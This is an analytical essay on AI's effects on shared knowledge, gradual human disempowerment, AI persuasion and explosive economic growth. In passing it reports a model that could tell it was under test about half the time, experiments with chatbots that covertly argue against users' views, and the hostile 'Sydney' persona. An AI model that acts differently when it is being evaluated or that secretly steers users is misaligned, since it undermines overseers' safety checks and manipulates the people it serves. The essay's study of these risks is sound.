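The easiest questions have declined fastest. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and used an AI system to grade the difficulty of a sample. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT's release to 7% three years after it, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in easy questions was concentrated in popular subjects, where AI had the most material to learn from.

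This shift toward advanced questions makes the decline look less harmful, since the thousandth question about loops adds little to what programmers know. But a rising share of advanced questions doesn't mean that their number is rising. If the total number of questions fell by three-quarters while the advanced share rose from 15% to 54%, there would be slightly fewer advanced questions than before.

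A smaller site shows how hard it is to identify the cause. Developers on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, posted 8,316 questions on their forum in 2022 and 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). The typical wait for a first answer grew to almost 13 hours. But questions had already dropped by 64% in the cryptocurrency slump of 2018 to 2020, and another slump began in 2022. The forum's most experienced members had also started to supply a much smaller share of the accepted answers before ChatGPT existed.

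On Reddit, Ibrahim and Zaki found no decline. They compared 26 communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities and ruled out a drop of more than 3.4% in the first six months after ChatGPT's launch. They then repeated the comparison for 66 dates before the launch and found differences as large as the published ones. Some of the reported declines may therefore be trends that began before ChatGPT.

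Kallel and El Louadi add that people may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company documents, where researchers can't see it. That would be better than not reasoning at all, but it wouldn't help strangers the way a public answer does. An AI company might learn from the chats, but outsiders can't read and correct what its model has learned as they can a web page.

Human page views on Wikipedia were about 8% lower in 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to a figure from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, cited by the Pew Research Center. The Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) confirms the decline but cautions that its size is uncertain because the Foundation changed how it detects bots. A University of Washington paper, described in Southern's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026), found that AI summaries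 in Google's search results reduced visits to Wikipedia from search engines by about 5%, though Google disputes the measure.

In the model, contributors matter more than readers because they renew shared knowledge. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the total number of active editors is still falling and that new registrations have dropped steeply, though more people are editing its image and data collections. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), Lyu, Siderius, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and colleagues found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views compared with other articles. Their evidence that people also edited those articles less was inconclusive.

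This evidence fits the first half of the knowledge-collapse model, in which people contribute less when AI answers their questions. The second half predicts that the decline in shared knowledge will eventually make AI advice in the same fields less useful to people. Kallel and El Louadi regard this prediction as the model's most distinctive test, and no study here has found it happening.

### Pooling more knowledge or weakening the advice

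Acemoglu and colleagues find that better pooling of human knowledge always helps. In the worked example, if 100,000 people instead of 10,000 shared what they learned, AI advice with a precision of 1 would no longer cause a collapse, and the success rate would settle at about 71%. But the returns diminish quickly, because the accuracy of AI advice that a community can tolerate without a collapse grows only with the logarithm of the community's size.

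AI could do some of the pooling, but relying on a single system for it has risks. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. In the model, replacing several specialised systems with one global system makes people's knowledge worse on at least one subject.

The other remedy is to make AI advice less precise on purpose. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) sets out a policy that temporarily bans AI advice while shared knowledge recovers, then permanently limits how accurate the advice can be. In the example, the best limit is near 0.2. If a government imposed that limit as soon as the AI arrived, the success rate would immediately drop from 83% to 71%, and some of the extra failures could be among patients whose doctors would otherwise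 have treated them correctly.

It is hard to imagine a government defending that, especially when nobody has measured how strongly effort responds. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that no company has a reason to make its product worse, and that regulators would struggle even to define accuracy across so many uses. They think limits might work in particular professions.

They see more promise in AI that helps people share what they learn, for example by turning a programmer's one-off fix into instructions anyone can use. In the model, the usefulness of each person's effort to others (λ_G) and the number of people pooled (I) matter only as a product, so a tenfold increase in either would help equally. Somebody would still have to check the instructions, because many plausible but wrong ones would make the shared pool less useful. Stack Overflow banned AI-written posts over this concern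 soon after ChatGPT appeared.

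## Would governments and markets still respond to people whose work they no longer need?

Shared knowledge helps people find out what has gone wrong, but someone with power still has to act on it. The postmasters knew that Horizon's figures were false, but for years they lacked the leverage to make the Post Office respond. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make six claims to argue that people could lose this kind of leverage once AI does most of the work.

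1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought to function.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
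5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse. Money can buy political influence, for example, which can bring in more money.
6. If they all drift together, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

Implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. A government can ignore a petition from nurses, but its hospitals close if the nurses leave. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. This dependence restrains governments even when nobody votes or protests.

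The third claim is the most disputed. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work might keep serving them because the law requires it or because they can vote it out. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether explicit influence, such as voting, could survive without the implicit influence people have because their work is needed.

### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Companies cater to people who have money to spend, and most people earn that money by working. If AI replaced that work, companies would have less reason to cater to people who had lost their wages, and strikes and boycotts would be less effective. But consumer spending could stay high if people had another source of income.

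Kulveit and colleagues think of culture as ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now, these could spread only through people, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems also wrote, recommended and consumed culture, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed. People slowly learned to recognise spam and crude propaganda, but new ideas might spread too fast for them to learn to resist.

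A pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily. One small example, which has done little harm, is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney, and their writing ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave like it.

States depend on people for taxes, administration and defence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make governments more responsive. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. A government with automated police and weapons would face less risk of either.

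Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they also lose basic necessities or freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People are well off but control a shrinking share of resources | People struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy |
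| **Culture** | Human art thrives but has little influence on the wider culture | Culture becomes incomprehensible to people or harms them |
| **State** | Services work and elections continue, but voters change little | The state treats people as a nuisance and restricts their basic freedoms |

They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and larger audiences than before but little influence over the states around them. Relative disempowerment would be enough to prevent course correction, since people can live comfortably and still be unable to change a policy. Absolute disempowerment would take more, such as AI-run businesses outbidding people for land and energy while governments did nothing to stop them.

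### How solving one problem can create another

The obvious remedy for lost wages is for the state to tax AI profits and share out the money. The invented figures below show how that could change household incomes in a country, excluding income from property.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Tax on wages | 20 | 0 |
| State payments to households | 10 | 90 |
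| Household income after tax | 50 | 105 |
| Share of household income that comes from the state | 20% | 86% |

Households now have more than twice as much money, but most of it depends on the government's goodwill. If everyone went on strike, they would withdraw work that earns 5% of output instead of 60%. The government could do them far more harm by stopping the payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people now rely on the state to make up for an economy that no longer needs them, while the state is also coming to need them less.

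The same thing can happen with culture. A government that regulates AI-made content to protect people from manipulation gains power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more control over the government would help limit that power, but also make the government more vulnerable to whatever was manipulating the voters.

Redistribution may still be the right policy, since without it the households in the example would have only 15. But they would need a way to make sure the payments continued.

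### Are oil states a good comparison?

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", whose income comes largely from sources such as oil. Their rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and citizens who pay little tax tend to be less involved in politics.

Political scientists disagree about how strongly oil weakens democracy. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil states may differ from other countries for reasons unrelated to oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no sign that growing reliance on resources made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to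 hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments captured revenue that foreign companies had previously kept. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends heavily on who receives the revenue.

In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib say they think the comparison with AI fails for a similar reason. They point out that the economist Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop the idea of the rentier state, applied it only to states whose income comes mainly from abroad and takes few people to collect. AI profits would be earned at home. If citizens owned the AI, the government would need them to pay taxes and keep production going, much as it needs workers now.

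This reply works best if many people own AI. If a few companies own most of it, the government will have to listen to those companies, but not necessarily to anyone else. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would spread ownership, and that voters could easily take over a single company that owned all the AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, fears instead that AI companies could become important enough to cut a country off from essential services, with an effect like that of a national strike. The government might then depend too much on such a company to confront it, even if voters wanted it to.

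Norway is the best-known example of an oil producer that has stayed democratic. Goldstein and Salib attribute this to the fact that its government still needs voters' consent and still needs private companies to help extract the oil. It probably also helped that Norway had been a democracy for generations when it found its first big oil field in 1969, so voters had a say in what happened to the money. That is encouraging for existing democracies, but Norwegians also kept working, paying taxes and serving in the army. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a windfall, which is easier than staying democratic when the state no longer needs its people's work.

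### Could people live on what they own?

Pensioners and landlords already live without working. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the review of agency research discussed earlier, builds on this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the people who own the companies and machines. He also sees no reason why competition would lead to AI systems owning property, since an owner who wants to compete can stop supervising an AI and tell it to make as much money as possible.

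Davidson expects wealth to become much more concentrated, since only a small fraction of people own enough assets to live on. A £200,000 pension fund earning 5% provides £10,000 a year, and many people have saved far less. Buying a share of the new wealth may also be difficult. A commenter on Davidson's notes observed that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

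Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. People might also own income in name without controlling it. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects customs duties in the king's name, though he has little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their power through open struggle. Charles I was executed, and Parliament overthrew James II. If people would lose control of their wealth only after losing a comparable struggle, they would at least know it was happening.

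Davidson asked why property would depend on the state any more than it does today. One answer is that the state would have less to lose by breaking its promises. A government that seized pensions now would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and a mutiny by police officers who have pensions themselves. If AI did most of the work and the policing, the government could break the same laws much more easily.

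He also suggests a way to make people less dependent on annual payments. The state could use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. A future government could still confiscate the money, but taking property from millions of owners is harder than leaving a payment out of next year's budget.

### Would elections be enough?

Goldstein and Salib expect voters to demand redistribution if AI displaces a large share of workers, and democratic governments to provide it. They draw on selectorate theory, which explains a leader's choices by the number of supporters the leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a leader has £1 billion to spend. If the leader needs the support of only 1,000 generals and officials, each can have £1 million. If the leader needs 10 million voters, each can have only £100, so spending the money on a health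 service worth £150 to each voter will win more support.

AI doesn't change this arithmetic as long as elections decide who governs. But the leader might need fewer supporters if machines could run the country and put down protests. Carvalho argues that elites who no longer needed the population would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income. He presents this as unlikely but catastrophic. He also says that advanced economies built their welfare states to prevent socialist revolution, a threat that automated police might remove.

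Goldstein and Salib discuss this problem using a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the model, the rich promise to share their wealth when the poor threaten to revolt. The poor don't believe them, because the rich could break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because the vote is hard to take away. If revolt became impossible, the rich would have no special reason to make this bargain.

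They reply that new weapons might make citizens more dangerous to governments, or that poor AI agents with goals of their own might demand redistribution. Neither possibility is very reassuring. A better reply, based on the model itself, is that most people in today's democracies already have the vote, and a government would need either broad consent or a coup to take it away. This suggests that a deliberate seizure of power threatens established democracies more than the loss of wages alone.

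Elections also help with course correction because voters can remove a government when they see things going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. But they might not react this way to relative disempowerment, because incomes would be rising and public services improving. Christiano's worry about proxies also applies, since voters who rely on misleading statistics may not see that anything is wrong.

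Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out serious opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. Kulveit and colleagues do consider the possibility of organised resistance, but argue that companies that profit from replacing people would use the money to influence politics and public opinion. That influence could defeat resistance, but wouldn't necessarily do so. People who expect to lose their leverage also have a good reason to use it early, and Jedlička expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

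Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that centralised control of AI is a choice. In the 1960s, computers were huge machines from companies such as IBM, and many on the left saw them as instruments of the military. Hobbyists who wanted small, cheap computers to give individuals more freedom started a movement that led to the personal computer. AI systems have instead been getting bigger and more expensive, and Barak worries that power will become concentrated by default. But he says lawmakers and institutions can give up some efficiency to protect people's autonomy. He wants no company, government or AI to have a monopoly on intelligence, and he doesn't think an AI's good character can replace checks and balances.

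Barak is right that greater computing power doesn't determine who controls it. But competition can push firms into choices that leave them all worse off, as it did with the two firms that dropped human review. Voters can get rules to prevent this only while the government still has to listen to them.

### Would AI advisers protect people?

Davidson thinks truthful, highly capable AI advisers would make gradual disempowerment much less likely. Everyone could have an AI that represented their political interests. It might read a long bill overnight and explain which clause would cut their income. Davidson even argues that not handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent.

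But good advice doesn't give people leverage. A postmaster with a brilliant AI adviser would still have needed access to the Post Office's records. Davidson also considers how the advice might go wrong. People may prefer an AI that flatters them, and a company may not want to sell one that warns customers about the effects of the company's products.

Kulveit argues that if a government's AI advisers served the institutions of the state, politicians might end up merely approving the advisers' decisions. If they served the president personally, a republic could turn into a dictatorship, though he expects that citizens and the rest of the state would fight that.

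Davidson finds it hard to see how the most powerful people would lose control if AI did what they wanted. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. Their AI advisers could warn them of the danger, and the group would be small enough to make a deal. After only a couple of days on the question, Davidson's rough guess is that a scenario in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

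He accepts that most people could lose their influence while a small elite kept its own. For everyone else, that would be nearly as bad as the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe. The elite would have little reason to correct mistakes that hurt only other people.

### Can AI change public opinion without people noticing?

Elections protect people only if voters can form their own views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can change those views. In the first three of its four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AI changed their views more than any kind of human persuader did.

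| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

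In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6p, and one with the AI raised it by 21.3p.

Most of the change in people's political views did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Earlier studies followed people for less time. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States.

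These people had agreed to talk with someone who openly argued for a position. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

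This is good evidence that a chatbot cannot easily change people's minds about a policy they rarely discuss with it. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of use, or of a company pushing many users in the same direction on many subjects. A one-point shift could decide a close referendum if it lasted until the vote. Kulveit and colleagues are also concerned with slower changes in what people value, which an eight-week experiment could not measure.

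AI persuasion has had no obvious effect on real elections. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them. Too many things affect an election for the result to show that the advertisements had no effect. But the low reply rate fits Tadepalli's explanation that AI can win arguments but can't make people listen.

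Chatbots can also slant political information without anyone planning it. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 Americans asked ChatGPT about the midterms with its memory of their past conversations switched on and then off. With memory on, its answers leaned slightly more towards each user's own party. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, and ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These preliminary results suggest that personalised chatbots might reinforce people's existing views, which would make it harder for a society to agree that something had gone wrong.

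*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded when they knew a chatbot was trying to persuade them. A label made little difference, but the more effective kind of disclosure worked on all 60 British policy issues in the study. However, a company that was secretly steering its users would not disclose it, and individual users would be very unlikely to notice a slant as small as the one in the ChatGPT audit, which was only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Outside researchers would therefore need enough access to the chatbot to check.

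## What would explosive growth do to the chance of correcting mistakes?

Even voters who keep their influence need time to use it. Audits, lawsuits and elections take months or years, and the Horizon error took more than two decades to put right. The harm from these delays depends on how much the world changes in the meantime, so it matters whether the economy could grow by 30% a year.

### The case for explosive growth

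Economists often describe production with a formula like this one, in which output (Y) depends on technology (A), labour (L) and capital (K), meaning machines, buildings and computers:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

A country can invest part of its output in more capital, but it can't build more workers. If it doubles its capital and the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 23%, because there are too few people to use the extra machines. If AI systems and robots could replace workers, the country could build labour too. Doubling both labour and capital would double output, which would double the amount the country could invest in the next round.

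Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, asked how cheap an AI worker would have to be for this process alone to produce growth of 30% a year, with no improvement in technology. They arrived at

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work and s is the share of output that people save. From computer prices in 2023 and a best guess at how much computation a human brain does, they put c at about $15,000. People would then have to save 20% of output, which is in line with what Western countries have saved in the past. The result is sensitive to the cost, as the formula implies for a saving rate of 20%.

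| Cost of an AI worker | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $5,000 | 65% |

The $150,000 in the top row comes from a high estimate of the brain's computation. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect the price of computing to keep halving about every two and a half years, which would bring that figure down to $15,000 in a little over eight years. Their figures leave out the cost of robots and assume that equipment wears out slowly. If equipment lost 30% of its value a year, people would have to save about 40% of output, as some East Asian countries have done.

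Technology would probably improve as well. For much of history growth sped up, because more output supported more people and more people had more ideas. Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, that this loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI that could do research would restore it, since a richer economy could build more AI researchers.

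New ideas do get harder to find. Going by an estimate for the American economy that Erdil and Besiroglu use, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25%. Still, an economy that doubled its labour, its capital and its research would produce two and a half times as much, and each doubling would take less time than the one before. Growth keeps accelerating in their model as long as

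β + 0.32 > 1

where β is 1 if doubling labour and capital doubles output, and lower if it falls short. The condition holds for any β above 0.68, so even an economy with fairly strong diminishing returns would pass.

### Weak links

These formulas assume that AI can do nearly everything. The main argument against explosive growth, made by Jones and Tonetti (2026) in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, is that production depends on many tasks and the slowest ones hold back the rest. A drug company with a brilliant AI chemist, for example, still has to wait for patients to finish a trial.

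Erdil and Besiroglu have a formula for this too. If a share f of tasks resists automation, and the others become so cheap that they no longer limit anything, output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

Here ρ measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. It is negative when every task is needed. If ρ is −1, which is within the range that studies of labour and capital support, the factor is 1/f².

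| Tasks that resist automation | Output rises by a factor of | Extra growth per year if this takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.04 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 4 | 7% |
| 25% | 16 | 15% |
| 10% | 100 | 26% |

Automating the first half of all tasks multiplies output by four, while going from 75% to 90% multiplies it by another six, so most of the gain comes late. Two people can therefore agree on the formula but make very different forecasts if one expects AI to get stuck at half of all tasks and the other expects it to reach 90%. The table also makes the generous assumption that AI labour is unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

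Jones and Tonetti used data on important sectors of the American economy to estimate the effects of past automation. Productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster at the tasks machines do than at the tasks people do. A firm that automates a task therefore gains mainly because machines improve faster than people, and that advantage takes years to build up. Automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two gave.

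Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, which they describe as preliminary, are low by the standards of AI researchers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their estimates that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, and thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine.

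*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, tries to combine both sides. In the model, investment buys computing power, which automates tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment. The model also includes bottlenecks between tasks and extra costs for building chip factories and data centres quickly. Its default settings still produce growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI's own staff call far too aggressive in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They added options that slow growth down, for example by making investors unsure how much AI will be able to automate. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, the model understates growth by leaving out progress in other technologies, and overstates it by assuming that AI without a body can do every job, when many jobs would need robots.

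Governments could also slow growth by law, for instance by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth altogether. They point to England, which banned the export of textile and other machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and people anyway, and Parliament had abandoned the bans by the 1840s. If they are right, a technology this profitable would still be hard to hold back after it turned out to be a mistake.

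### What forecasters expected by late 2026

In 2021 Davidson tentatively gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrived. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. A more recent RAND simulation compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Annual growth was higher where AI could replace people, by a mean of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. That increase is far from explosive, and RAND treats it as an upper bound because the simulation assumes that the AI is safe and works as intended.

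O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, found that published forecasts range from a few percent of extra output over a decade to growth that keeps accelerating. They attribute most of the gap to AI researchers expecting AI to match people at nearly everything, while most economists have modelled systems like those of a few years ago. Jones and Tonetti do consider much stronger AI, so they disagree with the optimists about bottlenecks instead.

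The clearest acceleration so far is inside the AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, looked at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

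In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took METR's estimate as a reason to shorten their forecasts. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029.

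Such a loop could start unusually easily in AI research, because much of the work happens on computers and gives quick results. It could run for years while construction, medicine and law held the rest of the economy back. The rest of the economy would still be at risk. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and still speed up the risks, because when every link in a chain matters, breaking one can do great damage. An AI that was superb only at software could help a criminal hack the financial system long before it raised GDP much. People might therefore face the problem of speed in some fields while growth still looked normal.

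### The arithmetic of delay

If a society takes T years to notice and fix an error while output grows at a rate g, then by the time of the repair the share of output that did not exist when the error was made is

1 − 1/(1 + g)^T

Over a five-year delay, output growing at 3% a year rises by 16%, so 14% of the final output was added during the delay. At 30% a year, output reaches 3.7 times its starting level, and 73% of it was added during the delay. The middle column below uses the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper.

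| Delay | New output at 3% growth | At 13% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| 5 years | 14% | 46% | 73% |
| 10 years | 26% | 71% | 93% |

Even at 13% annual growth, which is well short of explosive, nearly half the economy would be newer than a mistake made five years earlier. At 30% growth, a society would have to correct its errors in less than seven months instead of five years, about nine times as fast, to keep that share at 14%.

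The formula measures how much could depend on an error, but usually far less will. A flaw in ambulance-scheduling software wouldn't affect a new shipyard, but a flaw in a widely used AI model, or in the rules for who owns AI's output, could affect most of what people build afterwards. The formula also leaves out replacement equipment. Firms replace old equipment at any growth rate, and the replacements may depend on the error too.

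### How speed gets in the way

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the past hundred years of technological progress happening in ten. They expect something like this because global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking AI can do grows hundreds of times faster. If output kept pace with the technology, a century of 3% annual growth compressed into a decade would be about 34% a year, so their thought experiment fairly represents explosive growth.

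If this had happened starting in 1925, about 200 days would have passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

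MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that explosive growth would not speed up people and their institutions. If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same course. They suggest instead picturing the past century with the same inventions but everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. American regulators, for example, have to announce certain advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, a requirement that may have helped delay the first Covid vaccine. If change came ten times faster, as much would happen in those 15 days as now happens in five months.

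Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the same complaint about legislatures in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

Rapid growth can also hide harm. Suppose a hidden fault takes two percentage points off the growth of household incomes every year. If incomes would otherwise grow at 3% a year, they rise by 5% over five years instead of 16%, and people will probably ask what has gone wrong. If they would otherwise grow at 30%, they rise 3.4-fold instead of 3.7-fold. Households lose a similar share of their potential income in both cases, 9% in the slower economy and 7% in the faster one, but few people will demand an inquiry when their income has more than tripled. Harms that don't show up in incomes at all, such as a loss of political influence, would be even easier to overlook.

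O'Neill and colleagues go further and blame the pursuit of growth itself. They argue that AI trained in an economy devoted to endless growth would pursue the same goal at people's expense, and they want governments to cap resource use and aim for enough rather than as much as possible. The argument is loose, because developers don't train AI to raise GDP. But GDP is a proxy, and a government that judged its AI policy by GDP would have little reason to look for damage that GDP doesn't measure. O'Neill and colleagues also point out that more efficient factories tend to produce more rather than use fewer resources, so explosive growth could do severe environmental harm before anyone agreed to stop it.

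Stopping would also set a country back further. A country that pauses for a year while its rivals grow at 3% ends up about 3% behind them. If they grow at 30%, it ends up 23% behind after one year and 41% behind after two. A government might accept a 3% loss to investigate a problem, but the larger losses could change who would win a war.

AI companies already face a version of this choice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei has said Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Rodriguez writes that when OpenAI had outside testers examine its Astra model, the model could tell around half the time that it was being tested. The testers said they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

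In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development together. The letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted the option to exist, since nobody could invent a way to verify a pause in the few weeks when one was needed.

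### How growth could help

A poor society often knows what is wrong but can't afford to fix it. If a country kept spending 1% of its output on inspectors, auditors and safety research, growth of 30% a year would multiply that budget 3.7 times in five years. Much of the money could go on computing power for AI checkers. Adding experienced people would be slower, because training takes years, and ministers would not necessarily have more time to read what the checkers found.

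Growth also makes it easier to compensate people for mistakes. If an error costs its victims 1% of national output every year for five years, repaying them in full takes 4.7% of the fifth year's output at 3% growth. At 30% growth, the victims lose about 70% more money, but repaying them takes only 3.2% of the fifth year's output because output is so much larger. Explosive growth would therefore make it cheaper to pay for mistakes but harder to undo them. That is a good trade when people have lost wages, but not when the mistake is a prison sentence, a lost election or an extinct species.

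Going slowly also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If AI could bring such cures forward by a decade, a society that slowed down for safety would also be making a mistake, one it could never correct for the people who died waiting.

AI might also speed up institutions. The invented figures below break a five-year correction into steps and show how much time AI might save on each.

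| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 18 months | 2 months |
| Finding the cause | 12 months | 1 month |
| Agreeing on a remedy | 18 months | 18 months |
| Carrying it out | 12 months | 6 months |
| **Total** | **60 months** | **27 months** |

At 30% growth, output would increase by 80% during the 27 months. That is far less than the 271% it would gain in 60 months, but still five times the 16% of a slow-growing economy. Correction has weak links, just as production does, so even if AI made every other step instantaneous, output would still grow by 48% during the 18 months needed to reach agreement.

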